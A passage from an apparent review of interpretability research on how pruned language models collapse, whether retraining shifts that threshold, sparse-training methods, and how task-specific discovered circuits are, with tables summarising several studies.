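Here A is accuracy, p is the share of connections left, and p_c is the critical value of p. PE, the prediction entropy, measures how evenly the network spreads its answers over the ten classes. It falls to zero if the network gives every image the same label. If the exponent μ were 0.5, for example, A would halve when the distance between p and p_c shrank to a quarter of its value.

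The remaining weights changed little during most of the pruning and then changed a lot near the collapse, which suggests that the network reorganised and did not just weaken gradually. The pattern of connections also mattered. A pruned network could still learn, though less well than the original, after the researchers rewired it at random but kept the number of connections at each node. It could not learn when the same total number of connections was chosen entirely at random.

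These results establish a sharp drop in two small networks, but they don't fully establish a phase transition in either. For the fully connected network on Japanese characters, the data were too noisy to determine the exponents. Pesce and colleagues call the other exponents qualitatively consistent, which is weaker than showing that they agree. A strict phase transition must also sharpen as the system grows, so a convincing test would compare the same architecture at several sizes.

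The result doesn't carry over directly to language models. Pesce and colleagues report that without retraining, performance falls quickly and the critical behaviour is hard to see, but most of the language-model curves come from pruning without retraining. A transformer also can't become disconnected the way a grid can. The residual stream carries the token vectors straight to the logits even if every head and MLP block is removed, so the critical point would have to concern the routes that carry useful information, which are much harder to count. Qin and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for language models, but they mean the sudden jump itself, which isn't enough to show that the theory applies.

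### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers have studied these causes in different models and with different kinds of cut, so their results aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would apply several tests to one model with a confirmed sudden collapse in performance.

Removing parts at random can help show whether performance collapses because one indispensable part is lost or because spares run out. If one part is indispensable, removing 20 percent of the parts breaks the task 20 percent of the time. In the toy model with four parts per function, the same cut breaks it only 1 percent of the time. Occasional complete failures after small cuts therefore suggest an indispensable part, while reliable performance until much larger cuts suggests spares. Researchers could also measure self-repair at each size. If there are spares, self-repair should shrink as the circuit nears the size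 where performance collapses, because fewer backups remain.

A second test puts parts back into a model that has just failed. If the cut removed a critical weight, restoring that weight should repair ordinary text prediction along with every task. If the cut removed the last of several interchangeable parts, restoring any one of them should bring the task back, and restoring parts with other functions shouldn't help.

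Researchers could test whether layers depend on each other by comparing the effect of deleting whole layers with that of thinning every layer evenly, removing the same number of heads and MLP neurons each time. If the model needs a minimum number of successive steps, deleting layers should do much more harm than thinning them. Researchers could also copy the full model's activations at a middle layer into the cut model and run only the later layers. A correct answer would show that those layers still work and that the failure lies earlier.

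Testing the phase-transition account requires a family of models that differ only in size. The cliff should be steeper in larger models, but finding this wouldn't be decisive, because the toy model's cliff also steepens when it has more functions and more spares. The account's distinctive prediction is that measurements near the critical point follow power laws with the same exponents across sizes and architectures.

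## Can further training move the collapse threshold?

Recovery training has shifted several of the drops described so far. It restored part of the lost accuracy in pruned Qwen models, made a translation model usable after it had failed on every input, and helped less when models had lost too many layers. In all these cases, researchers finished cutting before they started training. Alternating small cuts with short rounds of training works much better for some tasks. But training changes the weights, so the circuit may no longer explain the model it came from.

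### Cutting and retraining in small steps

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a language model to do one task through as few edges as possible. It uses a graph of the model in which all the heads in a layer share one input, instead of the usual three inputs per head. This gives GPT-2 Small 2,041 edges instead of 32,491, so the counts below can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The paper removes edges by interchange ablation.

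The aim is to find the smallest set of edges that meets two conditions:

circuit accuracy ≥ full accuracy − 0.05

perplexity of the adapted model ≤ 1.05 × original perplexity

The second condition is there to stop the training from ruining the model's other abilities. Perplexity comes from 320 prompts that mix code, mathematics, prose and other text, with every edge switched back on. The procedure then works as follows:

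1. Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring 30 percent.
3. Freeze the original weights and train a LoRA adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the circuit's output probabilities match the original model's.
4. Test the result on 2,000 other prompts. Accept it if both conditions hold and the adapted model also stays within the accuracy limit with all its edges on.
5. Otherwise, restore the last accepted edges and adapter, and try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5 percent.
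6. When even the smallest cuts fail, return the smallest accepted circuit.

Ten accepted cuts of 30 percent would take GPT-2 Small from 2,041 edges to 58.

Edge Pruning and similar methods add a size penalty to the loss, so they can trade some performance for fewer edges. Senthil Kumar uses hard limits because accuracy often holds steady for many rounds and then collapses after a single cut. With a soft penalty, the procedure could accept that collapse in exchange for a smaller circuit, while a hard limit forces it to undo the cut.

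The adapter learns to match the original model's probabilities rather than the correct answers. Training on the answers could teach it a new way to solve the task through the remaining edges. Matching the probabilities makes this less likely, but it constrains only the output, not how the model computes it.

### How far the threshold moves

Senthil Kumar tested eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-4B, on four tasks: the names task, subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun between the subject and verb, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing Python documentation strings. The comparison circuits, extracted with EAP-IG from the unmodified models, could lose the same 5 points of accuracy. The table gives the average reduction for each task and the median circuit size in three of the models.

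| Task | Times smaller than EAP-IG | GPT-2 Small (2,041 edges) | Gemma-3-4B (10,745) | Qwen3-4B (43,993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 17.7 | 58 | 4 | 135 |
| Agreement | 5.1 | 453 | 180 | 190 |
| Repeated sequence | 18.2 | 160 | 4 | 88 |
| Documentation strings | 2.7 | 144 | 7 | 608 |

The condensed circuits were smaller than the EAP-IG circuits in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few huge ratios. In the other two combinations, the condensed circuits were about twice as large. On test prompts not used for training or selection, 91 of 96 runs stayed within the accuracy limit.

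Most of the gain comes from changing the weights. When Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without training the adapter, the circuits were larger in 29 of 32 combinations, by 7.4 times on average. Re-scoring the edges and adjusting the size of each cut therefore added little on their own. Training without cutting didn't work either, since it left the attribution scores spread over about as many edges as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by EAP-IG, roughly halved the size of the circuits but left them 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones.

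The effect was also limited to the task that Senthil Kumar condensed. After condensation on the names task, an ordinary EAP-IG search found names circuits 16 times smaller than in the original model, but circuits for the other three tasks typically stayed the same size.

Some of these sizes aren't collapse thresholds for the task. On documentation strings, accuracy stayed at 100 percent until the perplexity limit stopped the cuts, so a looser limit might have allowed much smaller circuits. The procedure can also stop too early. Senthil Kumar tried training the edge masks and the adapter together, as Edge Pruning might if its weights were trainable. This produced a valid circuit in only 12 of 32 combinations, but five of those were smaller than the condensed ones. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the jointly trained circuit had 5 edges, compared with 58 for the condensed one.

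### Why the cuts have to be gradual

To test whether it matters how a model reaches its final size, Senthil Kumar cut models to the same final number of edges in fewer cuts. The single-cut version ranked the edges once, removed all those below the cutoff and then trained the adapter. The five-stage version re-ranked the edges and trained after each of five cuts. A third version kept a random set of edges. Training after each cut lasted up to 2,000 steps, four times the limit for one round of condensation. The table gives median accuracy by final circuit size.

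| Route | 16 edges or fewer | 17–200 edges | More than 200 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| Five cuts | 0.450 | 0.780 | 0.977 |
| One cut | 0.026 | 0.533 | 0.823 |
| Random edges | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.479 |

For the smallest circuits, one large cut destroyed a task that gradual cuts to the same size preserved. The collapse threshold therefore depends on the order and pace of removal, even when every method includes training. Above 200 edges, five cuts worked as well as condensation, so gradual removal matters mainly near the threshold.

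Training time can't explain the whole difference. The five-stage version could use up to 10,000 steps in total, about as many as twenty full rounds of condensation, and still reached only 0.450. More likely, scores from the nearly intact model poorly predict which 10 edges can work together after training. With gradual cuts, the adapter can move the computation onto the remaining edges while the model still works, and the next set of scores reflects that change.

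However, the evidence for very small circuits is narrow. The first column covers one random seed and seven combinations of task and model, six of which use Gemma models.

### Testing every subset

A 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all, but a 400-edge circuit has 2⁴⁰⁰. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the 19 condensed circuits that had 13 edges or fewer, which took 5,952 tests. In 11 of these circuits, no smaller subset met the accuracy limit. Seven others had one to three more edges than they needed, and in the remaining one the procedure had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

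These circuits are minimal only for their final weights. The subset tests did not retrain the adapter, so they don't rule out finding a smaller working circuit after more training.

Senthil Kumar also removed each pair of edges in 48 circuits and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each edge alone. Every circuit contained at least one pair whose joint damage differed from that sum, and an edge typically interacted with about seven others. In 87 percent of the strong interactions, removing both edges did less damage than the sum. AND edges would produce this pattern, whereas backups would usually make the joint damage larger than the sum.

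The next table shows what happened when Senthil Kumar removed the whole circuit from the adapted model and left everything else running. The last column shows the effect of removing the same number of random edges as a control.

| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeated sequence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
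| Documentation strings | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient in the adapted models. Guessing would give 0.50 on the names and agreement tasks. The agreement score falls below that because the corrupted prompt has a noun of the opposite grammatical number, so the removed edges carry evidence for the wrong verb.

The choice of heads mattered too. When Senthil Kumar replaced each head that fed the logits directly with another head from the same layer, 30 of 32 circuits did no better than guessing.

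### Does the small circuit still describe the original model?

Senthil Kumar gives three main reasons to think so. In the median run, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the unmodified model on 96.5 percent of test prompts. The circuit's edges already ranked highly in that model. In the median case, an ordinary EAP-IG circuit contained all of these edges, compared with 8 percent of the edges in a random set of the same size.

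The third reason is that the circuit helps predict the original model's mistakes. Senthil Kumar used the margin between the circuit's candidate answers as a measure of confidence, and checked whether it was lower on prompts that the original model got wrong. The test was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error has a lower margin than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median AUROC was 0.894 for condensed circuits and 0.645 for EAP-IG circuits cut to the same size. Condensed circuits did better in 10 of the 11 cases with enough errors to test.

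All three results are weaker than they look. The adapter was trained to match the original model's probabilities, which partly explains why their answers and errors agree. A distilled student could agree just as well even if its internals were entirely different. The EAP-IG circuits in the overlap comparison were usually much larger than the condensed ones, and it took the top 13 percent of the original ranking to include every condensed edge. Those edges mattered in the original model, but the ranking doesn't show that they were enough to do the task or that they have the same function now.

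The names task allows a more direct check because Wang and colleagues found its circuit by hand and assigned each head a role. The condensed circuit in GPT-2 Small has 24 heads, including 17 of their 26. An EAP-IG circuit with the same accuracy has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Condensation kept all three Name Mover Heads but dropped three of the eight backups, so the condensed circuit works but contains only part of the published mechanism.

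Senthil Kumar then changed the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send about which name is repeated. If the model follows the published algorithm, its answer should change to the other name. It did so in 93 percent of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5 percent in the EAP-IG circuit and 64.5 percent in the unmodified model. Condensation evidently kept the signal's function. But the condensed circuit also follows the published algorithm more closely than the unmodified model does, probably because it has lost other routes that carry the same information. It may therefore compute the answer in a simpler way than GPT-2 Small does.

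The training also had side effects. On WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by 9 percent in the median case and about 70 percent in the worst. If the 5 percent limit had applied to this text, more than half of the 32 combinations would have failed. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell by 5 to 7 points.

The edge count also leaves out computation inside components. An MLP block counts as one node however much of the task it does. The adapter adds only 0.9 to 1.9 percent as many parameters as the model has, but it changes weights throughout the model, and its largest individual changes are in MLP blocks. Some of the computation may therefore have moved from the connections between components into the components themselves, which the edge count doesn't measure.

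The circuits work under interchange ablation but may fail under other kinds. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit for documentation strings in Gemma-3-1B got every prompt wrong. Like circuits from ordinary searches, most of these would need further work before they could run as separate models.

### Training for sparsity from the start

Condensation concentrates one task at a time in an existing model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) instead trained new models in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from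 and write to only a few of the model's internal channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right token. Each node was a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream, and each edge was one nonzero weight. They set every removed node to its average value.

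At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well, so the whole curve of circuit size against loss shifted. Removing the circuits also severely impaired performance on the tasks.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching token. People can follow every step, which is rarely true of a circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks.

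Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens to determine how many brackets should close a list. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to leave the outer bracket unclosed. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about the unpruned model on new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than the circuit's score on the prompts used to find it.

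The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team calls this compute requirement "terrible" and describes having to train new models as a downside. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark could then change the dense model's output too.

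Sparse weights alone don't guarantee small circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruned vision transformers had slightly larger circuits than the dense originals. The dense model's circuits used 7.3 percent of its heads and MLP units, and the pruned models' used 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. Limiting a model's connections during training gives it a chance to organise around that limit, which removing weights afterwards may not do.

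### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, chose a middle way, which starts from an existing model but applies to all text and not to one task. They gave every link between two tokens in an attention head a gate that is either open or closed. The chance that it opens is

σ(q · k)

where q and k are the query and key vectors of the two tokens and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a set limit. When the loss is under the limit, the pressure to close gates grows, and when the loss is over it, the pressure eases.

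GPT-2 Small ended up with 0.22 percent of its links active, and OLMo-7B with 0.44 percent. GPT-2 Small's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo-7B's only from 2.25 to about 2.29. To reproduce 90 percent of the logit difference on a task, the sparse models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads than the originals, and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer links. To copy a repeated string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 Small needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original.

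The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links, because the training did not remove any heads. It had already closed more than 99 percent of the links, so a circuit made of links was bound to be smaller.

| | Circuit Condensation | Sparse-attention training | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | An existing model | An existing model | Nothing |
| Applies to | One task | All text | All text |
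| Circuits are smaller by | 8.1 times (edges between components) | 1.4–4.5 times (heads), 5.4–97 times (links) | About 16 times (single weights) |
| Cost | About 3 hours on one A100 processor, typically | 7 days for GPT-2 Small and 14 for OLMo-7B on one H100 | 100–1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model |

The reductions are in different units, so they don't show which method is best. The methods also support different claims about the original model. Draye and colleagues found that only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same before and after training on the names and greater-than tasks. They don't regard this as a failure, because their aim is to replace a tangled computation with a simpler one.

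### Are the small circuits what the model really uses?

A LessWrong post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, describes a problem with pruning, the last step of Gao and colleagues' method. The author, a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models did. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but four findings suggest that they don't show how the unpruned models work.

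First, pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, a modified pronoun task in which a sentence about Leo had to continue with "is" and a sentence about Rita with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but a method that only uncovers existing mechanisms shouldn't have found a circuit for it at all.

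In another circuit, a head that attended strongly to the name in the original model attended equally to every token in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because it had kept only value signals that respond almost exclusively to names, so the head no longer had to locate the name through attention.

Individual nodes also responded to different features after pruning. One node responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

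The fourth finding is that a circuit can learn the wrong rule and fail on new prompts, without its score on the pruning prompts showing this. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Every pruning prompt contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The author pruned one model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. On sentences with two names of the same gender, many of these 77 almost always failed, although the unpruned model was right 81 percent of the time.

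The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair may be part of the explanation. In a heavily pruned model, rescaling can turn a few weak signals into a confident answer. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It improved one model's performance on same-gender sentences but worsened another's, so rescaling isn't the only problem.

The author used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. This difference limits how far the criticism applies to the original circuits. The author accepts that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but says it would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter reported that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Another, who works on splitting weights into components, had seen similar problems and explained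 that, with enough parts to choose from, pruning can remove important ones whose effects cancel, or remove only those that oppose the desired answer. This commenter recommended the adversarial test that Bushnaq and colleagues use.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. They argued that replacing nodes with averages should usually make a circuit look worse than it is. The nonsense task is evidence against relying on that argument, at least when nodes are replaced with zeros. But their successful prediction about long lists is evidence that some of the circuits are real. The criticism also doesn't apply to sparse training itself, as its author says. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could describe what many single weights in sparse models meant, far more than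 in dense models.

Parts can also change their function in ordinary models, so keeping a circuit's parts does not guarantee keeping its computation. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* removed the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights and left all 26 heads of the names circuit in place. The Name Mover Heads then made the right name less likely instead of more likely, and accuracy fell to 17.7 percent.

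Circuit Condensation is open to the same doubt, and more so in one respect, because it changes the weights as well as choosing the edges. The random-edge control partly addresses this doubt. If the adapter could learn the task through any set of edges, random sets would have worked, but none of them matched the condensed circuits. However, a method that chose well-placed edges and then trained a new shortcut through them would also pass this control. A stronger test would compare the condensed circuit with the original model on prompts that differ from the training prompts and for which two possible rules give different answers, as with the same-gender sentences. Senthil Kumar reports one related result, that the adapted models did worse than the originals on harder versions of the names task in three of the four model families.

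## Do the parts whose removal causes collapse belong to that task alone?

Removing a condensed circuit broke its task, while removing the same number of random edges did little harm. The circuit therefore matters more to the task than an average set of edges, but other tasks may need the same edges. Super weights are an extreme case, because zeroing one also ruins ordinary text prediction. Someone who zeroed one and tested only arithmetic would probably see arithmetic collapse and might conclude that the model stores arithmetic there. Siam and colleagues' maths models produced nonsense after losing their most maths-selective neurons, which suggests that the damage extended beyond maths.

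### What to compare a removal with

Removing a matched random set is a necessary control for lost capacity, but parts that every task needs would pass it easily.

To tell whether a circuit belongs to one task alone, researchers also have to test other tasks after removing it. Even then the results can mislead, because some tasks are more fragile than others. Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition from 95 to 20 percent, but on reading comprehension only from 95 to 85. The circuit looks specific to addition. But if removing the reading circuit also lowers addition to 20 percent, addition may simply fail first in any damaged model. Researchers can detect this only by removing each circuit separately and testing both tasks each time.

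Li and Subramani measure specificity by testing one task while varying the circuit they remove:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing other tasks' circuits

If addition loses 90 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 60 when other tasks' circuits are removed, its gap is 30 points. A task's gap can therefore be positive even when removing circuits that supposedly belong to other tasks severely harms its performance.

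### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3-4B.

They scored every part on 1,000 prompts per task, once with EAP-IG and once with relevance patching, and kept the top 10 percent for each prompt. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept on at least half of its prompts. They did this first with heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and then with single MLP neurons. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

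Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. If 60 of the 70 parts in one prompt's circuit are in the task's circuit, the share for that prompt is 86 percent. In the table, extra damage is how much more accuracy the model loses than it would from removing a matched random set of parts, as a share of its original accuracy.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
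|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage to own task | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks aren't specific to one task, though mostly the same parts recur from prompt to prompt. When circuits were found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but only a small fraction of the neurons that matter on one prompt matter on most other prompts.

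Even the neuron circuits aren't entirely specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55 to 72 percent on the colour and ARC tasks. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 percent. But removing the names task's own neuron circuit did not lower its accuracy at all.

### Why circuits made of blocks can't be specific

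The EAP-IG circuits lack specificity largely because of what they contain. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of those MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. A language model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks can't be expected to do any task, so a gap close to zero is unsurprising. The random control also fails for Gemma, because the model has only two MLP blocks outside the addition circuit, far too few to form a set of the same size and type.

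Relevance patching gives a fairer test, since its circuits usually contain more heads and overlap less between tasks. The average gap is still small, and almost all of it comes from the two Gemma models, at about 13 points each. In the other three models, the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. But these circuits did little more damage than random sets, so there was little damage that could be specific to one task.

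Li and Subramani also compared the circuits of each pair of tasks and separated the parts they shared from the parts unique to one of them. They used only parts that were selected on every prompt. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition, while removing the unique parts usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. However, removing the parts unique to addition reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

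In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads is an attention sink, which gives the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

Li and Subramani cite an earlier study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for the names task and a task about coloured objects shared 78 percent of their heads. Researchers have taken such overlap as a sign that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks, but the shared heads might be ones that every task needs.

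### Why neurons change from prompt to prompt

A test with sparse autoencoder features helps explain why small parts are reused so little. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features recurred on at least half of the names prompts, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

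This suggests why consistency and specificity trade off. An MLP block contributes to many computations at once, so it is important on almost every prompt of almost every task. A neuron usually does something narrower, so it matters to fewer tasks but also to fewer prompts within a task. Autoencoder features show the same trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, they were as specific as neurons, and their average reuse was 17 percent compared with 9 percent for neurons, mostly because of addition. Their one clear advantage was that they gave smaller circuits, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

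Some tasks may avoid the trade-off. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement worked on new prompts, probably because every prompt depends on the same distinction between singular and plural. Li and Subramani studied small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, on tasks that don't require long answers. They leave open whether larger models have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

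### Two scoring methods, two circuits

The two scoring methods often chose different parts. Their scores for components on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits overlapped by 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. The EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the scoring method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did.

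Neurons are still more specific than components under both methods, so that contrast is more reliable than any particular list of parts. The lists also depend on the corrupted prompts. In the colour and ARC tasks, the corrupted prompt has the same answer options in a different order, so the scores favour parts that track which letter is right over parts that hold the relevant knowledge. A neuron specific to ARC may therefore have nothing to do with science.

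### Forty-six tasks in four families

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found clearer separation in much larger models. They grouped 46 tasks into four families based on known networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they ranked the MLP neurons for each task by attribution patching and took the top 0.1 percent. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same family and by 3.0 percent for two tasks in different families.

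They then applied interchange ablation to each task's neurons and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the removed neurons | Other tasks in the same family | Tasks in other families |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
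| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Every set in a given model has the same number of neurons, so the sets from other families serve as controls of the same size. The bottom row exaggerates the typical effect because formal reasoning supplies about two thirds of the pairs within families. Weighting the four families equally lowers the 25.9 to 19.1, but the contrast with the right-hand column remains large. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with mean and zero ablation and with larger and smaller sets of neurons.

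These results show that neurons specialise in a family of tasks rather than a single task. Both columns measure damage to tasks other than the one the neurons came from, so the left-hand column is evidence against storage that serves only one task. Some tasks within a family are also very similar. One is written as "132 - 129 =" and another puts the same kind of subtraction in words, so it would be strange if they shared no neurons.

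Tasks in the same family also share vocabulary, which could create some of the overlap, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. They found only the division between language and the other tasks, which suggests that the finer separation depends on the model being able to solve the problems. The comparison isn't decisive, because GPT-2 is also far smaller and an attribution score means little for a task that a model can't do. But separate controls for the similarity of the prompts supported the same conclusion.

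The evidence for task-specific units is strongest for language tasks. *The LLM Language Network* (2024) selected units that respond to language and found that removing them severely impaired performance on language tasks, while removing random units did not. With the same approach, it found specialised units for reasoning and social tasks in only some models.

### Language and arithmetic circuits

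Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied edges and tested whether circuits were sufficient for a task, not what happened when they were removed. They ranked edges with EAP-IG on ten tasks in five models and kept the top 2.5 percent for each task. They then ran every task through every other task's circuit, applying interchange ablation to all the edges outside that circuit.

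The tasks were chosen to separate calculation from wording. One asks for the answer to a sum such as 2 * 1 + 3, another gives the sum in words, and a third asks the model only to spell out the formula. The table shows faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for some of the tasks.

| Circuit taken from | Calculation | Spelling out a formula | Subject–verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
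| Spelling out a formula | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words were almost interchangeable, so surface form doesn't determine the circuit. But the calculation circuit was nearly useless for the two language tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate.

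The separation is weaker in the other direction. On calculation, the two language circuits reached 40 and 48 percent of the faithfulness of calculation's own circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the category circuit reached 59 percent. Any set of edges of that size might achieve part of this, and testing a random set would have shown how much. The spelling-out circuit, whose task needs no calculation, reached 80 percent in Qwen3-8B. Kisako and colleagues suspect that fixed-size circuits for such easy tasks contain unnecessary edges. When they instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85, transfer between tasks fell.

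They also tested two tasks that require working out structure, where a shared mechanism seemed most likely. One asks which part of a formula to calculate first, and the other asks for the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, neither task's circuit could do the other task, with faithfulness of 0.14 and 0.18.

This kind of test can't show that removing one circuit would be safe for the other task. If calculation needs parts A and B, and grammar needs A and C, neither circuit can do the other's task alone, yet removing A breaks both. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't guarantee independent mechanisms, because a few edges may be important to several tasks.

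### Attention heads for grammar and arithmetic

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for minimum sufficient head circuits in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They defined such a circuit as the smallest set of heads for which, after removing the whole set, restoring *any* K of them (here, any ten) brings performance back above a threshold. The definition therefore selects heads that can stand in for one another.

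Chowdhary and colleagues applied the search to three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an equation is correct and whether a short word problem has the right answer. They used three cutoffs for how often the search selected a head. At the loosest, the grammar and equation circuits overlapped by about 20 percent. At the middle cutoff, the equation circuit overlapped about as much with the word-problem circuit (about 10 percent) as with the grammar circuit (about 9 percent). At the strictest, very little overlap remained between any of the tasks. They conclude that each task has its own "super-heads" as well as weaker heads that it shares with other tasks.

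The evidence for separate heads is thin. The search required restored heads to regain only a quarter of the performance lost when the most important layers were removed. For equations, that meant an accuracy of about 66 percent, compared with 99 for the full model and 55 without those layers. These accuracies came from a classifier trained on the model's final activations, not from the model's own answers. Chowdhary and colleagues also inferred separation from low overlap alone, without testing whether removing one task's heads affected the other tasks. The heads also varied between repeated searches for the same task, perhaps because a task has several circuits, which makes low overlap between two tasks less surprising.

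The four studies therefore support different claims.

| Study | Parts | How the circuits were tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Removing them | Random sets and other tasks' circuits |
| Han and colleagues | The top 0.1% of neurons | Removing them | Circuits from other families |
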